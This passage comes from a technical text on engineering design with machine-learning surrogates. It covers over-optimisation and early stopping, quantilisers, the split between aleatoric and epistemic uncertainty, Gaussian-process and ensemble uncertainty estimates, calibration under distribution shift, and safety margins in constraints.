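If too much search does harm, the engineer can stop early. A related method is the *quantiliser*, which draws a design at random from the top share q of a base distribution instead of taking the best one. It multiplies any design's probability by at most 1/q. If one base design in 1,000 is falsely feasible, a quantiliser that draws from the top 1% returns a falsely feasible design at most 10% of the time. With q = 0.1%, this bound rises to 100% and guarantees nothing. The bound also does not cover designs that the surrogate correctly rejects, so the engineer has to exclude those before drawing.

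In the power-law example, drawing from the top 5% gives an average true value of 0.92, while drawing from the top 1 in 2,700 gives 0.67. But with independent normal errors, less search leads to a worse design. Cutting the number of candidates from 1,000 to 10 lowers the winner's average true value from 2.29 to 1.09, and shrinkage would have corrected the forecast without that loss. In the self-improvement loops with 16 questions, accepting only changes that passed a significance test also reduced the gain on the question-classification task, by 7.4 points with the smaller model and 12.3 points with the larger one.

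Deciding when to stop optimising requires information about the true values. Khalaf and colleagues need a sample of answers with both predicted and true scores to calculate the best N. Huang and colleagues point out that the right N may differ between prompts and may be impossible to know in advance.

The best-of-N curve that Gao and colleagues found peaks at d = α/(2β), and stopping at half that distance still achieves three-quarters of the maximum gain. If the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to about 147 answers, then 6 answers are enough for three-quarters of the gain, and the true score does not fall back to that level until about 22,000 answers. If the curve has this shape, an engineer who suspects a decline but cannot locate it loses relatively little by stopping early.

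A penalty on the KL divergence is a less dependable way to limit optimisation. In the reinforcement-learning experiments of Gao and colleagues, it had the same effect on the true score as early stopping. Kwa and colleagues prove that it can fail completely when the predicted scores have a heavy tail. Moving a probability of c/t onto outcomes that score above t raises the average score by about c or more, yet the KL divergence approaches zero as t grows. The penalty limits the average change in the distribution, so it still allows a small chance of an extreme choice. A quantiliser rules this out by limiting how much any design's probability can increase.

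All these methods restrict the search equally whether the surrogate has plenty of data near a design or none. In the example with familiar and unfamiliar designs, stopping at 1,000 of each kind usually avoids the bad ones, but the selected design has a value of only about 3.2. An engineer who could recognise and exclude the unfamiliar designs could search a million familiar ones and obtain 4.86.

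## Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in a surrogate

To recognise unfamiliar designs, the engineer needs to know how well the data support the surrogate's prediction for each one. A single figure for total uncertainty does not show this, because it combines doubt about the average response with variation between units. *Aleatoric* uncertainty (relating to chance) is variation in the outcome that would remain even if the engineer knew the average response at the chosen inputs exactly. For example, reactors built to the same drawings still produce slightly different flows of benzene. *Epistemic* uncertainty (relating to knowledge) is doubt about the average response due to limited data or a limited model.

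In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) compare a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but a dictionary settles the meaning of the word.

When units built to design x vary, h(x) is their average constraint value. A unit fails if its own value is above zero.

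### Splitting the variance

Suppose that several models are plausible given the data. Model f predicts an average constraint value h_f(x) and a noise variance s_f²(x). Let Y be the value for one future unit, and let m be the average of h_f(x) over the models, weighted by their plausibility. Then

Y − m = (Y − h_f(x)) + (h_f(x) − m)

Square both sides and take the average. The product of the two brackets averages to zero, because under any given model h_f(x) − m is a fixed number and Y − h_f(x) has mean zero. What remains is the *law of total variance*:

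Var(Y) = E_f[s_f²(x)] + Var_f[h_f(x)]

The aleatoric part of the predictive variance is the average predicted noise variance, and the epistemic part is the variance of the predicted mean across plausible models. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) credits Depeweg and colleagues (2018) with formalising this split for a class of machine-learning models. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) applies the same formula to an *ensemble*, a set of separately trained surrogates. If three surrogates predict −2.5, −1.6 and −0.7, with noise variances of 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10, the aleatoric variance is 0.08 and the epistemic variance is 0.54. The total variance is 0.62, so the standard deviation is 0.79.

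The split is exact, but *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) points out that it describes uncertainty only through variances. Suppose nobody knows whether a membrane will crack, so h(x) has a 90% chance of being −1.85 and a 10% chance of being 0.65. The mean is −1.6 and the standard deviation is 0.75. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would put the chance of breaking the limit at 1.6% instead of 10%.

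### How noise in the data becomes error in the response

Both kinds of uncertainty can have the same physical cause. Noise that will affect a future unit is aleatoric uncertainty, while the error that noise in past results has caused in the fitted response is epistemic. If an engineer tests one design n times and the noise has standard deviation σ, the average result has a standard error of σ/√n. With σ = 0.75 and seven tests, this is 0.28. More tests would reduce it further, but the result for the next unit would still have a standard deviation of 0.75 due to noise.

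Away from the data, the same noise does more damage. For a straight line fitted to results at x₁, …, xₙ with average x̄, the standard deviation of the fitted response at x is

σ·√(1/n + (x − x̄)²/Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

With 20 designs spaced evenly from 0 to 1 and σ = 0.75, the standard error of the fitted line is 0.17 in the middle of the data, 0.32 at either end and 0.85 at x = 2. The standard error at x = 2 is larger than the standard deviation of the noise that caused it, even though the true response is a straight line.

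A deterministic simulator returns the same result for the same design every time, so all the uncertainty about its output is epistemic. Ovalle and colleagues added noise to their reactor data, but that noise distorts only the surrogate. The differential equations still give one benzene flow for the selected reactor.

A surrogate fitted to a deterministic simulator can still include a noise term. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of surrogates for computer-aided engineering, splits the variance of a Gaussian process into uncertainty about the response and a residual variance. Because the simulations have no randomness, the study interprets the residual variance as the surrogate's failure to reproduce every feature of the simulation. Mistaking it for variation between units would be a serious error, because the surrogate's error is the same for every unit built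 to the design.

A finished product can differ from its design, which introduces random variation. *Accounting for Uncertainty in Machine Learning Surrogates* (Tootchi and Du, 2025) treats variation in loads, materials and dimensions as aleatoric and the surrogate's error as epistemic. The two interact because the surrogate's prediction is less certain for a part whose dimensions drift away from the training data.

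### Two designs with the same chance of failure

Suppose the surrogate predicts a constraint value of −1.6 for each of two designs, with a total standard deviation of 0.8. For design A, the aleatoric standard deviation is 0.75 and the epistemic standard deviation is 0.28. These values are swapped for design B. All the distributions are normal and the limit is two standard deviations from the prediction, so a single unit of either design has a 2.3% chance of failing.

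| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one unit fails | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Chance that the average response breaks the limit | about 1 in 180 million | 1.6% |
| Chance that more than 1% of units would fail | 70% | 10% |
| Chance that more than 10% of units would fail | 1.1% | 4.9% |

Design A almost certainly meets the limit on average, and its failures come from variation between units. Design B will most likely have hardly any failures, but there is a small chance that the design itself is bad. When a unit of B fails, the design's average response violates the limit in about 55% of cases and is within 0.5 of it in nearly all the others.

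The engineer could have tested design A seven times, since that would leave a doubt of 0.28. Design B must be untested, because even one test with noise of 0.28 would reduce the doubt to 0.28 or less.

Leaving out uncertainty about the model would lower A's calculated failure rate from 2.3% to 1.6%, but B's to about 1 in 180 million. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from structural engineering. A structure has an average strength of 50, with a standard deviation of 10, and carries an average load of 20, with a standard deviation of 4. If these four numbers are exact, its probability of failure is 0.27%. If each is uncertain by about 20%, the average probability of failure rises to 2.2%, with a 95% interval from almost zero to 16%. *Including Epistemic Uncertainty in Engineering Decision Making* finds that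 this kind of increase is worst when data are scarce or failures are very rare.

Li and colleagues then add five measurements each of strength and load, and the interval becomes 0.4% to 24%. They describe this as a reduction in epistemic uncertainty. The spread shrank by 63% relative to the average, but the interval became wider in absolute terms. The measured strengths averaged 43.6 and the loads 31, both worse than expected, so the data moved the whole range upwards.

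### Why selection exploits errors in the response

The scatter of future units has not yet occurred when the optimiser compares designs, so it cannot have influenced the data, the surrogate or the choice. Ranking first therefore does not make a design's next unit any more or less likely to be a lucky one. But the error in the fitted response exists before the search begins, so the optimiser's curse applies to it.

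For a unit built to the selected design, the gap between outcome and prediction is

Y − ĥ(x) = (Y − h(x)) + (h(x) − ĥ(x))

The scatter, Y − h(x), still averages zero after selection. The residual, h(x) − ĥ(x), does not if the predictions are merely unbiased.

Suppose the engineer picks the lowest of thirty unbiased predictions for equally good designs, with independent normal errors. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.28, as for design A, the selected prediction is too low by 0.57 on average. If the standard deviation is 0.75, as for design B, it is too low by 1.53 on average. If the selected prediction averages −1.6, the true value is therefore −1.03 in the first case and only −0.07 in the second, even though the total uncertainty for a single unit is the same in both.

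Salač, Kupper and Sutter (2025), in *Asymptotic Optimality in Data-Driven Decision Making*, attribute the optimiser's curse to treating an estimated distribution as the true one when choosing a decision. They note that, under mild conditions, this method finds the best decision once data are unlimited. The curse then disappears, although individual outcomes are still random.

Selection can exploit scatter indirectly if the surrogate also estimates how much units of each design vary. An optimiser that seeks low scatter will tend to find designs whose scatter the surrogate underestimates. That error is also epistemic, because it concerns the noise level rather than the outcome of a particular unit.

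### When only the total matters

If the engineer will build one unit, cannot test anything first and has a correct posterior, there is no reason to prefer A to B, because the expected loss depends only on the chance that the unit fails. In the earlier example, with a saving of 4 and a loss of 100, both designs have a failure probability below the 4% threshold and are worth accepting. Selection does not change this, since a correct posterior mean is still right on average for the chosen design. Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that the source of uncertainty may be irrelevant to someone who is forced to decide, and say that Bayesians often argue this.

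The argument is sound, but only if all of its conditions hold. If the engineer builds 100 units, the expected number of failures is 2.3 for both designs, but the chance that every unit works is 26% for A and 88% for B. Assuming that failures were independent would give 10% for both. However, B has about a 1 in 60 chance that at least half of the units fail. A manufacturer may prefer A if it can replace a few faulty units, or B if it needs a whole batch to work.

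*Linking Models and Experiments, Volume 2* describes reliability for repeated use as the long-run share of systems that meet the requirement. Epistemic uncertainty is then uncertainty about that share. *A Method for Probabilistic Analysis in Structural Dynamics* proposes the epistemic probability of an aleatoric probability as a design measure, and illustrates it with the wind-induced movement of a tall building. The last two rows of the table above are measures of the same type.

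Separating the two kinds of uncertainty also lets an engineer judge whether another test is worthwhile. Testing one unit reduces the epistemic standard deviation to 0.26 for both designs, from 0.28 for A and 0.75 for B. If the result is exactly the predicted −1.6, the failure probability of the next unit hardly changes for A, at 2.2%, but falls to about 1 in 66,000 for B. If the tested unit instead fails with a value of 0.3, the predicted mean for B moves past the limit, while the failure probability of the next unit of A rises only to 4.3%.

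If the saving is 4, the loss is 100, and a failed prototype adds no further loss, one test improves the average outcome by about 1.8 for design B but only about 0.01 for design A. The improvement comes from being able to switch to the safe design after a bad result.

Finally, the posterior may be wrong. If the true epistemic uncertainty is twice what the surrogate reports, the failure probability rises to 4.4% for A and 15% for B. Repeated tests of one design can reveal an error in the noise estimate, but they reveal little about how wrong the surrogate is for other designs. An optimiser can also select designs where the surrogate is overconfident, so B's reported risk is less trustworthy than A's, even though the two are equal.

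### The dispute over the two categories

Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric depends partly on the model. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatoric otherwise. According to *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a review in ICLR Blogposts, they conclude that the label is a subjective choice that communicates which uncertainties the modeller intends to reduce.

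Suppose that most of design A's scatter comes from the age of the catalyst, which nobody has recorded. If catalyst age accounts for a standard deviation of 0.70 out of the total 0.75, adding it to the surrogate's inputs would reduce the scatter to 0.27. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give a similar example, in which two overlapping classes become separable once a second feature is measured, and *JUCAL* (2026) also notes that extra features can reduce supposedly irreducible noise. But recording the age in past data helps to predict how a new reactor will behave only if the engineer will know or control its catalyst's age. Otherwise, the engineer must still allow for the full scatter when trying to meet the limit.

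Misspecification is harder to classify because definitions differ. Hüllermeier and Waegeman separate *approximation uncertainty*, which comes from estimating the best model in a family from limited data, from *model uncertainty*, which comes from choosing the wrong family. They count both as epistemic. The review on ICLR Blogposts describes a competing view, which defines aleatoric uncertainty as the error that the best model in the chosen family would still make with unlimited data. Under that definition, a straight line fitted to a curve has aleatoric error even if the data contain no noise.

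The earlier dose example shows why this second definition is dangerous in optimisation. With the peak at 0.99, unlimited data determine the slope of the line exactly, so the epistemic term is zero. Treated as noise, the misfit has a standard deviation of about 5.8, but the prediction at the selected dose is too high by 99.5. For selection, the relevant distinction is whether an error already exists when the search begins, so misspecification belongs with epistemic uncertainty.

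Defining epistemic uncertainty as whatever more data can remove has another problem. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that this definition can contradict the usual measure, which is how much knowing the right model would tell one about the outcome. Suppose a membrane either cracks above a certain temperature or does not, and all the data come from below that temperature. Knowing which case holds would remove all the uncertainty about whether the membrane cracks in a hot reactor, so that uncertainty is epistemic by the usual measure. But more tests at low temperature would not reduce it, while one test at high temperature would remove it.

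Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into the part that more data of the same kind can reduce and the part that only data from a different source can reduce. The boundary is gradual in practice. If one random design in 1,000 were hot enough to be informative, the engineer would need about 1,000 random tests on average to find one. An optimiser often selects such designs, and testing the selected design is then much more useful than adding random training data.

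*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further and recommends replacing the two categories. It argues that researchers use them for too many different quantities, such as the spread of the data, the accuracy of a model and the amount its uncertainty would shrink with more data. It instead defines uncertainty as the loss the decision-maker expects from the best available choice. The reducible part depends on the loss function, the learning method and how new data are gathered. The values of 1.8 and 0.01 for testing designs B and A are reductions in this expected loss. They are more directly useful than the variance split for deciding what to do next, but calculating them requires the costs and a model of the possible test results.

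The University of Waterloo's *Separation of aleatory and epistemic uncertainties in probabilistic assessments* raises a different objection, that separating the two can lead people to misread the confidence bounds on a probability. Li and colleagues defend the separation because a single updated failure probability doesn't show how much of it comes from ignorance. The example of the two designs supports separating them when units are built repeatedly or tests are possible, provided the engineer also reports the overall 2.3%.

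### Problems with the usual measures

People who accept the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty still disagree about how to measure them. Suppose a surrogate predicts whether a design is feasible, and only two models remain plausible, one giving a probability of 0 and the other a probability of 1. According to the review on ICLR Blogposts, epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it means disagreement between models, but close to zero if it means the number of models still plausible. An engineer should prefer the disagreement measure here, because the design's feasibility is completely unsettled.

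For predicted probabilities, the most common measures use entropy instead of variance. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) summarises several objections to the entropy-based epistemic measure, including that it is not highest under complete ignorance, and adopts a variance split that avoids them. But a better formula does not guarantee a good estimate. The review cites Mucsányi and colleagues, who tested twelve methods and found rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999 between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates. Designs with a high value for one nearly always had a high value for the other, so the two estimates provided little separate information.

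Disagreement within an ensemble can also vanish while epistemic uncertainty remains. In Young's experiment, sets of eight small networks were trained on a problem whose true epistemic uncertainty was fixed at 0.368. During training, the networks' disagreement fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 because they all converged on the same hedged prediction.

Ansari, Seidel and Babaei (2025), in *Uncertainty separation via ensemble quantile regression*, show that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can be mistaken for each other. They trained surrogates on noise-free data from a simulated robot arm, leaving out a range of angles for one joint. Their method wrongly reported aleatoric uncertainty in the gap, but this error disappeared after four rounds of adding data there. In another problem, the data were noisy and too sparse in some regions, so each surrogate fitted the noise differently and their disagreement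 looked epistemic. Adding data corrected this too. An engineer can also measure scatter directly by repeating a test at the same inputs, but each repeat uses a test that could have gone to a new design.

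## Estimating epistemic uncertainty from sparse data

Epistemic uncertainty concerns the response at untested designs, so an engineer cannot measure it by repeating a test, which measures scatter. The engineer has to infer it from the existing results and from assumptions about how quickly the response changes between them. In the *sparse-data regime*, where there are few oracle results relative to the size and dimension of the design space, the estimate depends largely on those assumptions.

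### Gaussian-process variance

A Gaussian process needs the tested designs, their results, a noise level and a *kernel*, which is a formula for the correlation between the responses at two designs. Bafna, Jadhav and Sweet (2025), in *Taking the GP Out of the Loop*, describe a common one, the squared exponential:

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2ℓ²))

The *length scale* ℓ determines how far apart two designs can be before their responses are almost unrelated. If the prior variance is 1 and the noise variance is σ₀², the posterior variance at x is

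σ²(x) = 1 − kᵀ(K + σ₀²I)⁻¹k

Here k lists the correlations between x and each tested design, K contains the correlations among the tested designs, and I is the identity matrix. The subtracted term is how much the data reduce the uncertainty.

The test results do not appear in this formula, so for a fixed kernel and noise level, a surprising result changes the prediction but not the variance. The results affect the variance only through the length scale, noise level and prior variance, which software usually sets to the values that make the observed results most probable.

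Suppose there is one input, the prior variance is 1 and the only data point is an exact observation at 0. The formula becomes σ²(x) = 1 − exp(−x²/ℓ²). With a length scale of 1, the standard deviation at x = 2 is 0.99, so the observation barely reduces the uncertainty there. If the engineer wrongly sets the length scale to 3, the standard deviation at the same point is 0.60.

The mistake also changes the prediction. Suppose the response is a constraint value with a prior mean of 0, and the test at x = 0 gave −1, which meets the limit. The prediction at x is then −exp(−x²/(2ℓ²)).

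| Distance from the test | Standard deviation, ℓ = 1 (correct) | Standard deviation, ℓ = 3 (wrong) | Chance of breaking the limit, ℓ = 1 | Chance of breaking the limit, ℓ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 22% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 45% | 9% |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 50% | 22% |

At a distance of 1, the wrong length scale understates the risk by a factor of more than 100, so staying close to the data does not protect against this mistake.

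### Learning the length scale from a few results

A single observation cannot be used to detect the error, because it is equally probable under every length scale. Two exact results a distance of 1 apart provide some information, but if the true length scale is 1, they are still more probable under a length scale of 3 than under the true one about 42% of the time. A third result at the same spacing reduces this to about 16%.

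In one dimension, a few more tests will usually reveal a large error. But a design with 30 variables may need 30 length scales, and the response may change quickly in one region and slowly in another, which a standard kernel cannot represent.

The engineer can give the length scale a prior distribution and average the predictions over the values that remain plausible, instead of choosing one value. With equal weight on 1 and 3, the standard deviation at x = 2 is 0.88, which includes the disagreement between the two predicted means of −0.14 and −0.80. The estimated chance of breaking the limit is then 27%, which is still below the correct 45% but much safer than 9%. If experience with similar products justified a weight of 90% on the length scale of 1, the estimate would be 41%.

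The practical evidence for averaging is weaker. Li, Rudner and Wilson (2023), in *A Study of Bayesian Neural Network Surrogates for Bayesian Optimization*, compared surrogates in sequential searches that use uncertainty to choose the next test. Averaging over the settings of a Gaussian process did not generally work better than using the best-fitting ones. But they judged each surrogate by the best design it found, not by the accuracy of its uncertainty. Averaging may matter more offline, where no later test can reveal overconfidence.

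Neural networks also depend on prior assumptions, which are harder to interpret. Li, Rudner and Wilson studied Bayesian neural networks, which average over many plausible sets of weights. They found that when a network was fitted to only four results, its uncertainty changed greatly with its depth, width and prior variance, and collapsed when the prior variance was too small.

### Deep and bootstrap ensembles

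To build a *deep ensemble*, the engineer trains several copies of a neural network on the same data from different random starting weights. The average of their outputs is the prediction, and the variance of their outputs is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. A *bootstrap ensemble* also varies the data. The engineer trains each network on n results drawn at random with replacement from the original n, which leaves out about 37% of the original results on average.

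Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, divide the variance of a network's prediction ŷ into two parts:

Var(ŷ) = E_D[Var_γ(ŷ)] + Var_D(E_γ[ŷ])

D is the dataset and γ is the set of random choices made in training, such as the starting weights. E_D[Var_γ(ŷ)] is the variance due to training, and Var_D(E_γ[ŷ]) is the variance due to having one dataset rather than another. A deep ensemble measures only the variance due to training, because all its members share one dataset. A bootstrap ensemble also approximates the variation between datasets by resampling the data, but this only reuses existing results, so in the example with a single observation every resample would be identical.

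Neither part includes bias. Suppose that regularisation smooths out a sharp rise in the constraint value, so the networks' predictions at some design are too optimistic by 1 on average. Predictions also vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 between datasets and 0.3 between training runs. A large deep ensemble would give an uncertainty of 0.3, while its typical error would be √(1² + 0.5²) = 1.12. Adding networks would not reveal the bias, because they all share it.

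Jiménez and colleagues demonstrated this with an ensemble of ten networks fitted to a curve that oscillates rapidly on the left, with almost no noise, and is smooth but noisy on the right. On the left, all the networks missed the oscillation in much the same way, so the ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty was low and its estimate of noise was high. A network that also predicts the noise level is trained to match that prediction to its own errors, so its predicted noise variance is roughly the true noise variance plus the squared error in its predicted mean.

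To measure the full variance, the researchers trained networks on 20 fresh datasets, with ten random starts for each. The deep ensemble's epistemic estimate was too low by this measure, as were those from the other methods they tested, including bootstrap ensembles. The researchers recommend treating such estimates as lower bounds, checking for bias separately and using several methods together.

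*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) is more favourable to ensembles. Its experiments suggest that randomness in training accounts for most of the epistemic uncertainty, which would explain why deep ensembles often work well. The proportion may differ between problems, but an ensemble's uncertainty estimate still leaves out any bias that its members share.

### Monte Carlo dropout

*Dropout* switches off a random subset of a network's units at each training step. *Monte Carlo dropout* also does this when the network makes predictions. The engineer runs the same design through the network perhaps 20 times and uses the variance of the outputs as the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The method requires training only one network.

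The result depends on p, which the engineer chooses. Consider a linear model with inputs xᵢ and weights wᵢ that drops each term with probability p and divides the remaining terms by 1 − p to keep the average unchanged. The variance of its output is

(p/(1 − p))·Σwᵢ²xᵢ²

With a single term equal to 1 and p = 0.3, the standard deviation is 0.65 whether the weight was learned from ten results or a million, so more data does not necessarily reduce the uncertainty estimate.

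Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024), in *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, checked how such estimates change with the amount of data and the size of the network. They expected epistemic uncertainty to fall with more data and to rise with a larger network, because more functions can then fit the same data. They tested this on three image-classification datasets, using networks with two hidden layers that ranged from 128 and 64 units to 2,048 and 1,024.

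A larger network raised the dropout estimate of epistemic uncertainty in at most 12% of comparisons and the deep-ensemble estimate in at most 17%. More data usually lowered both estimates, but on one dataset it lowered the deep-ensemble estimate in only 42% of comparisons. Some methods also gave abnormally low estimates with very little data. Fellaji and colleagues attribute these failures to poor approximations of the posterior and leave open whether they occur in regression. If they do, an engineer could make a surrogate appear more certain by choosing a larger network.

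### Distance to the nearest data

Bafna and colleagues estimate uncertainty from the distances to the ten nearest tested designs. They treat each result as an independent estimate of the response at x, with variance s₀² + c·d². Here s₀² is the noise variance, d is the distance and c is a constant. They weight the results by precision, which gives an epistemic variance of

1/Σᵢ[1/(s₀² + c·dᵢ²)]

In their experiments with up to 50,000 results, choosing the next design was roughly 10 to 100 times faster than with the Gaussian-process version of the same search, and the final designs were about as good.

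Treating the results as independent underestimates the uncertainty when tests cluster. With no noise and c = 1, one test at a distance of 2 gives a standard deviation of 2. Ten tests at almost the same point reduce it to 0.63, although they provide little more information than one. A Gaussian process accounts for this duplication through the matrix K.

For noise-free problems, Bafna and colleagues do not fit c, because their search only needs to rank designs by uncertainty. A ranking is enough to choose the next test, but it does not give the probability that a design breaks a limit. Distance also gives no information about sudden changes, such as a membrane cracking just above the highest temperature tested.

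### Separating noise from ignorance

In the *ensemble quantile regression* of Ansari and colleagues, each network predicts a low and a high quantile of the outcome. The gap between the quantiles measures aleatoric uncertainty, and disagreement between the networks measures epistemic uncertainty. Training penalises errors asymmetrically. For the 95% quantile, for example, it penalises predicting too low 19 times as much as predicting too high by the same amount.

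The noisy test problem mentioned earlier is a function of two inputs. The researchers removed the data from two regions and added random noise in two others. The epistemic map highlighted all four regions, though it should have highlighted only the two without data. The researchers then added data wherever either kind of uncertainty was high and retrained the networks. Within two rounds, only the noisy regions remained uncertain.

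The study presents its results as maps without error rates, so it does not show how accurate the separation is. The procedure also needs new tests, so it does not work offline. The noisy regions show that epistemic estimates can be too high as well as too low, so an engineer cannot treat them as strict lower bounds.

### Calibration away from the training data

An uncertainty estimate is calibrated if, for example, its 95% intervals contain the true value 95% of the time. An optimiser's designs come from a different source than the training data, which is called a *distribution shift*, so calibration and accuracy measured on held-out designs may not apply to them.

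Much of the evidence on shift comes from image classification. Fellaji and colleagues summarise earlier benchmarks of *temperature scaling*, which divides a network's scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. It generally works well on familiar data but falls short after a shift. Most methods in those benchmarks also made confident predictions for images unlike those in training.

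In their experiments, a deep ensemble gave a higher estimate of epistemic uncertainty to an image from another dataset than to a familiar one in 69% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the dataset. The estimates therefore help to recognise unfamiliar inputs but miss many of them.

The experiments by Thind and colleagues described earlier are more direct evidence for engineering design. In those experiments, margins that covered most random designs often covered far fewer of the selected ones. Conformal calibration, which sets an interval's width from held-out errors, has the same weakness if the held-out designs are a random sample.

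### Why an optimiser finds underestimated uncertainty

Suppose the optimiser accepts a design only if its predicted constraint value is at least two standard deviations below the limit. A design can pass this test because its prediction is low or because its standard deviation is too small. The search therefore selects for errors in the uncertainty estimate as well as errors in the prediction.

Suppose the surrogate predicts a constraint value of −1 in each of 30 regions, and the correct standard deviation is 1. The optimiser should reject every region, but it estimates the standard deviation from the spread of five networks. If their predictions are normally distributed, this estimate falls below 0.5 about 9% of the time, even if a very large ensemble would give exactly the right spread.

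If these errors are independent between regions, at least one region passes 94% of the time. The accepted design appears to have a risk of at most 2.3%, but its actual risk is 16%. With ten networks instead of five, a region passes by mistake 33% of the time. Adding networks reduces this random error but does not correct a bias they all share.

The same thing can happen with a Gaussian process where the response changes faster than the length scale implies. The reported variance is too small there, so a risky design can look safe.

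Tian and colleagues describe a related failure in a sequential search that multiplied each design's expected improvement by its estimated probability of being feasible. Far inside the infeasible region, the search could overestimate the improvement so much that the product was still the highest of any design. Testing such a design hardly changed the feasibility model, which had already predicted that the design would be infeasible, so the search kept proposing similar designs.

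### Physics-informed uncertainty

Researchers can sometimes check a surrogate's prediction against a physical law without running the oracle. *Physics-Informed Uncertainty Enables Reliable AI-driven Design* (Xue, Ooi and colleagues, 2026) tests this on frequency-selective surfaces, thin sheets whose repeating metal pattern lets some radio frequencies through and blocks others. Each pattern is a symmetric grid of 18 by 18 pixels, which allows about 35 trillion designs. The researchers simulated 10,000 random patterns over about two months and trained the surrogate on 8,000 of them. Even thousands of results can be sparse, since these 8,000 cover only about one in four billion possible designs.

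The surrogate predicts the transmitted signal T and the reflected signal R as complex numbers. The electromagnetic field must be continuous across the surface, so their real parts must satisfy 1 + Re(R) = Re(T), and their imaginary parts must be equal. The physics-informed uncertainty is the total violation:

|Re(T) − Re(R) − 1| + |Im(T) − Im(R)|

On 1,000 held-out patterns, its rank correlation with the surrogate's actual error ranged from 0.53 to 0.75 across the four predicted quantities, compared with 0.54 to 0.75 for the disagreement between ten networks.

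The physical check needs only one network, but it detects only errors that violate the physical law. If the predicted real parts of T and R are both too high by 0.3, the violation does not change. A network built to satisfy the equations exactly would have zero uncertainty by this measure, however wrong its predictions were.

The researchers then searched for band-stop patterns, which block a chosen band of frequencies and were rare in the training data, and band-pass patterns, which let a band through and were more common. They used a *particle swarm*, in which a group of candidates moves towards promising designs over 30 iterations. A run succeeded if its best design, simulated with the electromagnetic solver, had an average error against the target below 0.1. They ran each method 100 times per target.

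| What guided the search | Band-stop success | Band-pass success | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate, all candidates drawn to one shared best design | 10% | 0% | 35 s |
| Surrogate, each candidate drawn to its own best design | 28% | 99% | 36 s |
| Ensemble uncertainty | 24% | 99% | 390 s |
| Physics-informed uncertainty | 23% | 96% | 108 s |
| Ensemble uncertainty and solver checks during the search | 52% | 100% | 444 s |
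| Physics-informed uncertainty and solver checks during the search | 45% | 100% | 158 s |
| Solver used for every candidate | 79% | 100% | 1,419 s |

The standard swarm failed because one design with overestimated performance could pull every candidate towards it. By itself, removing the shared best design raised band-pass success from 0% to 99%.

The methods guided only by uncertainty explored by moving the candidates towards uncertain designs. For the band-stop target, this was no better than using the surrogate alone. Success rose to about 50% when the solver also tested one design per iteration and used the results to guide the search.

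Xue and colleagues did not test a search with the same solver checks but no uncertainty estimate, so their results do not show how much the estimate contributed. Their abstract gives a success rate of over 50%, but only the ensemble version reached it. Its lead of seven percentage points over the physics-informed version is only about one standard error. The physics-informed version has a clearer advantage in speed, since each run took about a third as long.

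### Gaussian processes and ensembles at constraint boundaries

Tian and colleagues compared deep ensembles with Gaussian processes for predicting which designs are feasible, using 12 problems with 2 to 30 variables. They ran each search with ten random seeds, starting from ten tested designs and continuing to 200. A test revealed only whether the design was feasible and, if it was, the value of its objective.

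The researchers measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the proportions of feasible and infeasible designs classified correctly, on 10,000 random designs. An ensemble of five networks was more accurate and more stable than the Gaussian process. Replacing the ensemble with a Gaussian process made the search significantly worse on half of the problems. The researchers attribute the Gaussian process's weaker performance to standard kernels, which assume a smooth response, whereas the boundary between feasible and infeasible designs can be sharp or irregular.

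The comparison favours ensembles for locating a complicated boundary, but it doesn't show that their uncertainty is accurate. Networks trained by ordinary maximum likelihood were overconfident, and the search worked much better with *variational inference*, which fits an approximate posterior distribution. The Gaussian process used a standard kernel with default settings, so a more suitable kernel might have reduced the difference.

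### The choice of method at different data sizes

For a smooth numerical response with few variables and only tens of results, the evidence favours a Gaussian process, preferably with an informed prior on the length scales. Li, Rudner and Wilson found that deep ensembles performed relatively poorly, which they attribute to limited data. When they combined one surrogate's predictions with another's uncertainty estimates, Gaussian processes gave better uncertainty estimates, while some Bayesian neural networks often gave better predictions. For pass-or-fail data with an irregular boundary, the results of Tian and colleagues favour ensembles.

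When hundreds of test results are available, the evidence does not show which surrogate to choose. Li, Rudner and Wilson found that deep ensembles improved greatly with more tests, and that no surrogate was best on most problems. On problems with many variables, standard Gaussian processes did worse than *infinite-width* neural networks. These networks are themselves Gaussian processes, with a kernel derived from a neural network, so the choice of kernel can matter as much as the choice between a Gaussian process and a neural network.

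With thousands of results, ensembles, nearest-neighbour distances and, where a suitable law exists, physical checks are preferable because they take less computing time. The studies show that these methods can support a successful search, but not which gives the most accurate probability that a design breaks a limit. To find out, researchers would have to compare the methods on the same data and measure how often their intervals contain the true value at the designs an optimiser selects.

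## Safety margins in the constraint

An engineer who knows roughly how wrong a surrogate can be may allow for the error in the constraint itself. The simplest way is to add a fixed *margin*, m, to the predicted constraint value and accept a design only if

ĥ(x) + m ≤ 0

For the benzene reactor, ĥ(x) is 50 minus the predicted flow, so with a margin of 2, only designs with a predicted flow of at least 52 qualify. An accepted design can be infeasible only if its residual is larger than 2.

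### How large a constant margin must be

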